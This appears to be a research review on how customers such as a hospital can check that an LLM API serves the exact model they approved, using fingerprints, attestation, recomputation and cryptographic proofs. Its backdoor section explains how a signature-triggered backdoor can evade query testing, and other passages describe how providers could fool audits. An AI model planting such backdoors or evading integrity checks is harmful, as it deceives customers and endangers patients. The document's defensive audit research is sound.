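*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs only text. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied, much like the images near a decision boundary that reveal changes to a classifier. These prompts work because a low temperature magnifies small differences between token scores. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each has a 50% chance, and a small change to the model raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the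 split becomes 51/49, too small a change to notice easily, but at a temperature of 0.01 it becomes 99/1.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and batching noise make some prompts behave as if they were tied. The researchers found such prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints by sending random single tokens and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, usually with five prompts and three answers per prompt each day, and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a newer, larger one.

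*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the same fixed set of prompts for every endpoint, so it doesn't need new ones after each change. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. The system adds up evidence over successive fingerprints instead of judging each one separately, which helps limit false alarms from frequent testing. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantisation at the next check, without false alarms. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

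### Problems with the reference and the settings

All these comparisons depend on the quality of the reference. The hospital can download and run a model with published weights, but for a closed model the best available reference is usually the developer's own API. If the developer replaced the model there too, the hospital's provider would match the reference, but both would differ from the version the hospital approved. The hospital could detect the change using answers saved at the time of approval, as long as it had collected enough of them.

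A reference copy of the genuine model can also give misleading results if its settings are wrong. Gao and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date into every prompt, but the providers' versions apparently did not, so they had to adjust their own copy. Numerical precision can also matter. In their set-up, Llama 3.1 8B solved 67% of a set of programming problems with 32-bit weights and 39% with 16-bit weights.

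Hidden system prompts are harder to deal with, because the tester can't copy instructions that the provider doesn't publish. A test may detect that the answers differ without showing whether the instructions or the weights caused the difference. The hospital should probably care about both. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on X three times. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

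Legitimate updates make reference fingerprints out of date. A provider may retrain a model to fix a safety problem, and the hospital then has to evaluate the new version and record a new fingerprint. If the hospital adopts whatever the endpoint now serves as its new reference without evaluating it, it will approve any unauthorised changes along with the authorised ones.

### Providers that prepare for the test

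A dishonest provider can look for audit prompts, as in the attacks on image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues warn that tests which repeat the same prompts are easier to recognise, so their own test uses ordinary questions, each only once. They did not try it against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

None of Bruckner's questions looks unusual on its own, but a sudden run of 120 requests for random numbers, colours and animals from a hospital's account would. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions and mixing them with ordinary traffic. No one has yet tested whether rewording changes the fingerprint.

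Providers can also make a test impractical without treating testers differently from other users. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring more expensive. Chauvin and colleagues do not report a reason for the change, which may have been unrelated to audits.

A provider could also train a substitute model to imitate the fingerprint. Bruckner argues that a cheaper model could match the real one on arbitrary everyday questions only by becoming almost equivalent to it, which would eliminate the savings. But Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that inexpensive fine-tuning can make a weaker model pass as a stronger one in several representative fingerprint checks while remaining useful for ordinary requests.

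### Why a deviation is not proof of fraud

A statistical test can show that two sets of answers differ by more than chance, but fraud also requires that somebody knowingly misled the customer. Several confirmed deviations had ordinary causes. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Zhu and colleagues found that MMD flagged a Mistral model served by Hugging Face in every trial because the API left out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, MMD flagged the model in 21% of trials. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also reports that differences in serving software can produce false results even at reputable providers.

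Some providers disclose practices that could change the answers. Fireworks, for example, had said that it sometimes reused stored answers for similar prompts, which might explain its one flagged endpoint in the 2024 audit.

Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model and found that ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Because the other 95% of pairs of different models were also beyond that point, this doesn't support Bruckner's claim that the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. A few of the gaps were very large, such as 0.716 between two providers of Llama 3.2 3B, compared with a median of 0.463 for different models. Bruckner presents even these as deviations that the companies can check and contest, since updates, permitted quantisation and caching could all contribute.

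A deviation also doesn't show that the answers got worse. In the 2024 audit, the flagged Fireworks version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 68% of the programming problems, about the same as the 32-bit reference, while Perplexity's version solved 6%. The hospital therefore has to repeat its clinical evaluation after a deviation and ask the provider what changed.

A hospital that asks its provider about a suspected change may not get an answer. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. A contract requiring notice of every change to the model, its precision and its system prompt would help, because the hospital could compare the dates of those notices with the dates in its own monitoring records.

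## What behavioural tests cannot rule out, and what attestation adds

The hospital's tests can reveal a change only if it affects the queries that the hospital happens to send. Suppose a change affects a fraction e of the queries a tester would send, and the tester always notices an affected answer. If the queries are independent, the number needed to see the change with probability 1 − d is about

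n ≈ ln(1/d) / e.

For a 99% chance of detection, d is 0.01 and ln(1/d) is about 4.6. A change that affects 1% of queries then takes 459 queries to detect, and one that affects a millionth of them takes about 4.6 million. Language models require more queries than this, because their answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so one odd answer is weak evidence.

After 459 unaffected answers, the same formula lets the hospital be 99% confident only that any change affects less than about 1% of queries like the ones it sent. If the model summarises 1,000 notes a day, a change just under that limit could still alter almost ten of the summaries.

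### Backdoors with a secret trigger

Sensitive inputs make e larger, so fewer queries are needed, but they work only if the change also affects inputs other than the trigger. The face-recognition backdoor that He and colleagues exposed did affect other inputs, probably because retraining the model to respond to the trigger also moved its decision boundaries a little.

If an attacker can avoid such side effects, the tester has to find the trigger itself. Even a tester who knew that the trigger was ten random lower-case letters would need about 650 trillion random guesses for a 99% chance of finding it. The trigger's rarity doesn't protect patients, because the attacker decides when to use it.

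Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant a backdoor without detectable side effects if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly wants to sell a service that tells applicants which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank always approves the loan.

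The company can do this with a digital signature. It keeps a secret signing key and gives the classifier an added check that uses the matching public key. The check treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the classifier works normally. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, and a tester cannot make one without the secret key.

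Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient tester can find any input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ, even if the tester can query both. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Comparing answers with a trusted reference model would therefore not help the hospital find such a backdoor.

But this result concerns testers who can only send queries. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who can inspect the model. If an attacker added the backdoor after the hospital had approved the model, the model's hash would also change.

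Their second result covers testers who have the weights, but it applies only to two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random features. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one kind assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The proof for the other makes a similar assumption about sparse PCA, a statistical problem. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the lattice version: people without the key can find even stronger ways to mislead the model than the backdoor provides.

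So the 2022 results don't show that anyone has put a backdoor in a deployed model, or that one could be hidden in a modern language model from an expert who has its weights. Later work has extended them, with restrictions:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its cryptographic machinery far from practical.
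- Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Its backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is less than full control over the answer.
- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) hides backdoors in modern image networks, but has no proof that they are fully undetectable to someone with the weights.

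*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Against such an attacker, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that activates the backdoor. The hospital has neither the weights nor the examples, so this result doesn't help it much.

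### Cheaper models that look the same

A provider that only wants to save money can also be hard to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested common detection methods on 8-bit copies of models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. To tell each original from its 8-bit copy, the researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of classifier had separated unrelated models about 98% of the time. Rounding the weights probably shifts many token probabilities slightly without creating consistent differences in wording.

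Benchmark scores hardly differed either. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84%. A tester comparing only overall scores would need roughly 130,000 independent questions to detect that gap nine times out of ten, at a 5% false positive rate. On one set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher than the original.

Asking a model what it was could reveal its family, but rarely its size or precision. The researchers could make other models claim to be Llama by adding a system prompt. The MMD test, which compares samples of answers, detected the swap for the larger models when every answer came from an 8-bit copy. When only a fifth of the answers did, the test flagged a change about as often as it would for an unchanged model.

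Log probabilities are more informative than text because even small changes to the weights affect them, but harmless differences in hardware and software affect them too. The researchers ran the same model on two kinds of Nvidia chip, and with different serving software, and got different values within the first 20 tokens. They also sent 100 prompts to commercial services with the randomness turned off, and the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

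The first version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* called log probabilities the strongest software method, but the later conference version concludes that this noise makes them ineffective in production. Chauvin and colleagues had more success with log probabilities, but only for comparing an endpoint with its own past behaviour.

### How attestation works

Attestation avoids the statistical problem by identifying the software and weights directly. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or alter its data. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes a design with one such environment on the main processor and another on the graphics processor (GPU). It works roughly like this:

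1. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the first software that it loads. That software checks the contents of the disk, including the program that serves the model, and this program hashes the model's weights. Any change to the software or weights produces a different hash.
2. The serving program creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements and identifies the public key. It signs with a key that outsiders can trace to the chip's manufacturer.
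3. The hospital's software uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection. Only the measured program has the private key, so the provider cannot show a genuine report and then send the patients' notes to a different machine.
4. Before sending any notes, the hospital's software verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the values that the hospital approved.

The provider has to publish the serving program so that outsiders can check what it does, but can keep the weights secret. The hospital only needs to know that the weights' hash hasn't changed.

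The table shows what this protection cost in speed when the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

| | Ordinary server | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for first token, 1 request (ms) | 65 | 71 |
| Wait for first token, 64 requests at once (ms) | 68 | 79 |
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 |

A busy server lost less than 3% of its output. It was running a small model on one GPU, so the loss could be different for a model that has to be spread over many GPUs.

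### Model names and what they refer to

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a safety claim remains useful only if people can tell which system it was about. A model's public name is not enough to identify the system. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

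OpenAI's API has also returned a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. This was true even of dated names, which users generally take to mean a fixed version. OpenAI does not explain exactly what the codes cover, so a new code might mean different hardware running the same weights. Either way, the hospital could not use the codes to recognise the model it approved.

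Attestation would give the hospital a code with a known meaning, but the code would change with every harmless software update. The hospital would need a list of approved codes, and somebody would have to review each new one. If a provider's configurations vary as much as OpenAI's codes suggest, reviewing them could be a lot of work.

### Recomputing an answer

An auditor who has the weights can also check an answer by running the finished text through the model again. This is faster than generating the answer because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text together. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that it is often three to five times faster in practice. Checking every answer would therefore take very roughly 20% to 33% as much computing as generating them, and checking one answer in 100 would take about 0.3% at most.

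*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save some of the model's internal values for the auditor to compare. For every 32 new tokens, the provider's software selects the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer, since rounding affects large values least. It then stores a polynomial that passes through all of them, which takes less space than listing each value and its position. For example, the values 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3 both lie on the line y = 2x + 3, so storing 2 and 3 is enough to recover both values. The record for each 32 tokens takes 258 bytes.

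In tests on three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues report that its fixed thresholds miss smaller deviations such as quantisation. They also point out that a provider could write the answer some other way, run it through the advertised model once, and save a perfect record of the model's internal values. TOPLOC would not detect this, because it checks whether those values fit the text, not whether the model generated the text.

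Karvonen and colleagues' own main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words too. The provider and the auditor use the same seed, so they get the same random numbers. For each possible token, the software calculates

z_i = s_i + T × g_i,

where s_i is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and g_i is the random number. It picks the token with the highest z. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.6, their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.7, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so an honest provider returns the second token. If the provider returned the first, the auditor would record a gap of 0.2.

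An honest provider's gaps are few and mostly small because rounding errors matter only in near-ties. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. Token-DiFR averaged the gaps over 300 tokens and detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.999. A second version, which compares compressed internal values, needed only two tokens, but it requires the provider to send extra data. Small changes were harder to detect when the auditor had to allow for different hardware. For one model, this made it difficult to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

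Recomputation also prevents a dishonest provider from recognising which queries are tests, because the hospital can choose which answers to check after receiving them. The sampling limit still applies, though. If the hospital checks 1% of its answers at random, a single answer altered by a backdoor has a 99% chance of going unchecked. Checking every answer would probably expose the backdoor, unless the auditor's copy of the model has the same one.

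### Proving the calculation

Companies that keep their weights secret won't give every customer a copy for recomputation. A cryptographic proof lets a customer check an answer without one. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights W. With each answer y, it sends a proof that

y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the prompt, r is the random seed and F is the model's calculation. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also keeps the weights secret.

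Such proofs used to be far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg (2026) tested one of them, Sable, on a model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. If a hospital requested 1,000 summaries a day and each one, together with its source notes, came to 4,096 tokens, proving them all would cost about $64 daily.

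The other is FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). One of its intended uses is to expose routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The table compares the two systems using Solberg's description of both. FlashProve's overhead comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

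| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Overhead | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | about 19 MB per request |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including random choices | One token by default |

Sable suits models whose weights are already public. If a company used it for a secret model, about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights. FlashProve avoids this leak, but it doesn't check random choices, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.

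Both systems also change the model slightly, because they need exact whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. The hospital would need to evaluate and approve the whole-number version, because that is the version the proof covers.

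Storage may be another obstacle. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposed design for commercial services, needs at least 32 bytes of storage per parameter. For a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, that is almost 13 terabytes.

A provider can save most of the time a full proof would take by proving only a sample of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a calculation and 12 milliseconds to check a proof. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 7B. But sampling can miss an error outside the sample.

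### What a valid report leaves open

With attestation, the hospital no longer has to trust the provider to say which model it runs, but it does have to trust the company that made the chip. Anyone who steals a signing key can produce valid reports for software that never ran. An attacker might also extract secrets through a side channel, such as a chip's timing, power use or memory traffic. This is a particular concern because the provider usually has physical access to the machine. Recomputation and cryptographic proofs don't depend on the provider's chips, but they can have flaws of their own. For example, FlashProve's protocol has a computer-checked proof of soundness, but the program that carries it out has only been tested.

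A report also covers only what the system measures. If the system prompt, safety filters or reference documents are kept outside the measured software, the provider can change them without changing the report. The hospital should therefore ask for a list of everything the measurement includes.

Attestation and cryptographic proofs also require the provider's cooperation. Ristea and Mavroudis say that attestation needs special hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI services. They see behavioural fingerprints as the option for people whose providers won't cooperate, and recommend dividing the test prompts into a public set and a secret set that changes over time. If a provider has tuned a changed model to pass the public tests, the secret prompts may still reveal the change.

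Finally, a model can be the one the hospital approved and still be unsafe. If its developer planted a backdoor during training, the hash will still match every day, and recomputation and proofs will correctly confirm that the approved model produced the harmful answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove that it trained a model as agreed, using random numbers supplied by the customer. This could prevent backdoors that depend on tampered randomness, but only if the customer can specify the training procedure, which a hospital renting a finished model cannot do.

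## When one kind of fingerprint is used for the other's job

A hospital whose provider offers neither attestation nor proofs might run the hundreds of summaries it receives each day through a classifier that recognises models by their style. If the style hasn't changed, the hospital might wrongly conclude that the model hasn't changed either. An investigator could make the reverse mistake and treat a provider's clean audit as evidence about who wrote a letter.

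Suppose a company hosts a fictional language model called Heron. The content fingerprint is the result of a style classifier trained on Heron's answers. The integrity test sends chosen prompts to the hosted model and a reference copy, and compares their answers. The table shows the likely results in four situations and a conclusion that would be wrong in each.

| Situation | Content fingerprint | Integrity test | Wrong conclusion |
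|---|---|---|---|
| Heron is intact, and the text is its unedited output | Heron | Unchanged | Either result establishes the other |
| Heron is intact, but somebody paraphrased its output | Weak match, or another model | Unchanged | Heron didn't write the text |
| Heron has a backdoor, but its ordinary outputs look normal | Heron | Probably unchanged | The model is intact |
| Another model wrote the text, and somebody rewrote it to resemble Heron's work | Heron | Unchanged | Heron wrote the text |

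When the model is intact and the output is unedited, both tests give correct results. This agreement may be why people think one test can replace the other.

Paraphrasing changes the text without changing the model. If the hospital's own software rewrote each summary in plainer English, a style classifier might wrongly flag the model as altered.

In the backdoor case, the classifier correctly attributes the text to Heron, but this doesn't show how Heron behaves when the trigger appears. The integrity test will probably miss the backdoor too.

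The rewritten text is the most misleading case because a clean audit can make the false match seem more credible. Heron would pass the audit whether or not it wrote the letter, so the audit isn't evidence either way.

### How weak evidence adds up

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under another. For the clean audit and the letter, the ratio is 1. A style classifier's verdict on a single text may have a ratio only a little above 1, but many such verdicts can add up to strong evidence about which model a service runs.

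Suppose the hospital pays for Heron Large and suspects that it is getting Heron Small. A classifier labels 61% of each model's answers correctly, the accuracy that Modarres and colleagues measured for two closely related Llama models. If it labels a answers "Large" and b answers "Small", and the answers are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of Large is

(0.61 / 0.39)^(a − b).

One answer labelled "Large" gives a ratio of about 1.6. If the classifier labels 61 of 100 answers "Large" and 39 "Small", the ratio is 1.56²², or about 19,000. If the counts are the other way round, the evidence favours Small by the same amount. A hospital that had been 95% sure it was getting Large should then be about 99.9% sure it was getting Small, assuming these are the only two possibilities.

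In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) worked out the theory of distinguishing human text from machine text, and the same mathematics applies to distinguishing the text of two models. If the two kinds of text differ at all, the error of the best possible test falls roughly exponentially as the number of independent samples grows. In their bound, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/δ², where δ measures the difference between the two kinds of text, so halving δ quadruples the number of samples.

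In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether pooling ordinary conversations helps distinguish chatbots that run the same model with different system prompts. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77 with one conversation from each chatbot and 0.94 with 50 from each. Having another model paraphrase every reply lowered the figure by about 0.10, but pooling ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94. They consider 50 conversations practical for monitoring a busy API, and three to five more realistic for tracing a scammer.

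### Why correlated outputs count for less

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the answers are independent evidence. If the hospital asks Heron the same question ten times and gets the same answer each time, a classifier that misjudges the first answer will misjudge the other nine too.

Suppose the 100 answers consist of ten summaries for each of ten patients, and the classifier's labels for one patient have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation:

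100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18.

The 100 answers provide about as much evidence as 18 independent ones, so the likelihood ratio falls from 19,000 to roughly 6. The hospital would learn more from one summary for each of 100 patients.

Repeated text can also make a method look better than it is. When White and colleagues matched conversations with suspected scammers, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.96 to 0.81 after they removed messages that appeared in both conversations of a pair. A scammer's script is a clue, but another scammer can copy it, and a script that appears in 50 conversations is still only one clue.

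### When ordinary outputs can reveal a substitution

Pooled outputs can reveal a substitution if their traces are fine enough to separate the approved model from its likely replacements. SPRINT relied on such traces to check image-model versions. For text, *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 80 answers, four to each of 20 everyday prompts, to identify the exact model among 115 candidates, which always included the true one. It was right 81% of the time when it picked the closest stored reference, and 90% when it used a trained classifier.

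However, other things can change a model's outputs as much as a substitution does. Hu and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers by slightly more than the average difference between two models of the same family, so they stored references for each model at eight settings. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes one statistical description of word frequencies for both attribution and detecting substitution, and it also lists a change in users' prompts as a cause of drift. For example, a winter flu outbreak could change the hospital's summaries without any change to the model.

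Earlier turns in a conversation are another cause, and a dishonest reseller can exploit them. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied resellers that send the first four turns of a conversation to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. Customers resend the whole conversation with each message, so later turns cost more, and the switch cut the bill by 52% to 61%. The cheaper model also tended to imitate the style of the earlier replies. A classifier recognised 97% of DeepSeek's replies as not coming from Claude Sonnet when DeepSeek had handled the whole conversation, but only 72% when it had taken over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a smaller model from Sonnet's developer, the figure fell from 87% to 54%.

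Standard integrity tests had the opposite problem. Tian tried the MMD test on nine models, using reference answers from fresh conversations. When the genuine model answered late in a long conversation, the test rejected it in 55% to 100% of trials, depending on the model.

Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the reference model the same conversation. At each turn the auditor checks, the developer's official API answers the same message four times. The auditor ranks the reseller's reply among these answers and converts the rank into a score u between 0 and 1, which is low if the reply looks less like the advertised model than the official answers do. With only four references, one turn can expose at most 25% of substitutions at a 5% false positive rate, so the auditor combines several turns:

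X = −2 Σ ln u.

A single score of 0.14 would not be convincing, but four of them together give an X of 15.7, just above the 5% cut-off of 15.5. In tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the advertised models, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions after four turns and wrongly flagged 5.6% of conversations with no substitution. Checking four turns from Sonnet cost about 45 cents.

Which changes an audit detects depends on how it scores the replies. When Tian used a style classifier, LINEUP flagged changes in temperature, system prompt or numerical precision in at most 14% of conversations. It flagged a changed temperature every time when Tian instead used the probability that the advertised model gives to each reply. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of model substitutions but only 8% of small temperature changes. An audit that misses most small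 changes suits a customer who only wants to know which model is answering, but not a hospital that has approved one exact configuration.

### Why an audit cannot show who wrote a text

Even a thorough check of a service today does not show that it wrote a letter found elsewhere. The letter may date from last year, when the name "Heron" referred to different weights, or a person may have written it. Showing that Heron can produce the letter would not help, because most chatbots will repeat text pasted into the prompt.

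Liu and colleagues distinguish between binding provenance to a text when a model creates it and inferring provenance afterwards. An audit does neither for the letter. Linking the audit to the letter requires a record from the time of writing, such as an entry in the company's output log. A service with attestation could also sign each answer together with the time and the hash of the weights. Anyone with the letter and its signature could then confirm that this version of Heron had output those exact words. For edited text, a log that allows approximate matching would be more useful.

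### Proving that one model came from another

Ownership fingerprints serve a third purpose, which is to help a developer show that a suspect model descends from its own, even if somebody has since fine-tuned or compressed it. A developer might need to show this when another group builds on its model without credit. In 2024, a model called Llama3-V turned out to be an uncredited derivative of this kind, and its developers withdrew it after public scrutiny.

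That is nearly the opposite of what the hospital needs. If somebody fine-tunes Heron, a good ownership test should still recognise it as Heron, while a good integrity test should report a change. An ownership test also needs evidence of descent itself, not of a trait that related models merely tend to share. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) compared how many tokens different APIs counted in the same 30 texts. The counts perfectly separated related from unrelated models in the first 12 pairs. Chen could test only six of 12 new pairs, and the method missed two of the four related pairs among those six. It had detected a shared way of processing text, which related models don't always have.

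Some ownership fingerprints are intrinsic. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the difference between how a model internally represents harmful requests, which it should refuse, and harmless ones. They give the model thousands of prompts of each kind and average its internal values at each layer. If h is the average for harmful prompts and s the average for harmless ones, the layer's refusal vector is

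r = (h − s) / |h − s|.

With two values per layer, averages of (4, 5) and (1, 1) differ by (3, 4). Dividing that difference by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). Xu and Sheng average the vectors from the middle layers and compare models by cosine similarity.

In one test, comparing refusal vectors matched all 76 modified models to the right one of six families. The vectors' similarity to those of the original model was between 0.97 and 0.99 after quantisation and between 0.68 and 0.93 after full fine-tuning, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. Pruned and distilled models were harder to recognise. Because refusal vectors stay similar when a model is modified, they are a poor test of its integrity.

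A developer can also implant a fingerprint, strictly speaking a watermark, before releasing a model. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) fine-tune a model to give set answers to ten secret questions. The developer makes a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt", then computes a cryptographic hash of each question together with the full set of questions and the list of answers. The hash determines which answer the model must learn for that question.

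The hash is meant to prevent false claims of ownership. Without it, somebody could ask another company's model ten odd questions, note the answers, and present them as a secret fingerprint. With it, a false claimant has a negligible chance of guessing all ten assigned answers, but needs only two correct answers to claim ownership. A court should therefore ask for proof that the owner fixed the questions before the dispute began.

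Two answers are enough because an unrelated model rarely gives even one. Russinovich and colleagues assume a chance of 1 in 1,000 per question, based on their measurements. The probability of at least two accidental matches in ten is then

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000.

Chain & Hash usually survived fine-tuning and quantisation in its developers' tests. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) presents a newer implanted fingerprint that also survived distillation, which defeated five earlier fingerprints. But in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a hostile host could make 65% to 100% of verification queries fail for ten schemes, including Chain & Hash, with little loss in the model's usefulness. Xu and Sheng have not tested refusal vectors against targeted attacks.

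### Which evidence suits whom

A newsroom with one suspicious letter should look for a signed record first and ask likely providers to search their logs. A style classifier's result is worth publishing only if the newsroom can pool many texts from the same source that don't all follow one template.

In court, a dated log entry or a signature is much easier to defend than a resemblance in style. An expert who relies on style could give a likelihood ratio, name the alternatives it covers, and leave the court to weigh it against the other evidence. The expert should also have error rates for texts of similar length and editing. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes a test with mathematical limits on its errors. These limits depend on the length of the text and the number of candidate models.

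API customers can start with a cheap behavioural test, as long as the reference answers come from the same time, settings and kind of conversation as the answers being tested. Customers that a rare change could seriously harm, such as hospitals, should also ask for attestation or proofs.

Model owners have to prepare before release. They can implant secret questions and leave a dated copy with a third party, which would let them check a suspect API without seeing the model's weights. They should also keep the original weights so they can compare them directly with the suspect model's if a court later grants access.

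Regulators may be able to demand the weights from the start. A hash can then show whether a company is using the exact version the regulator assessed, and refusal vectors can show which family an unfamiliar model belongs to. Xu and Sheng suggest keeping a registry of vectors for approved models. In their tests, similarity fell to about 0.5 after someone deliberately broke a model's safety training, so a regulator could treat a drop of that size as a reason to repeat the safety evaluation.
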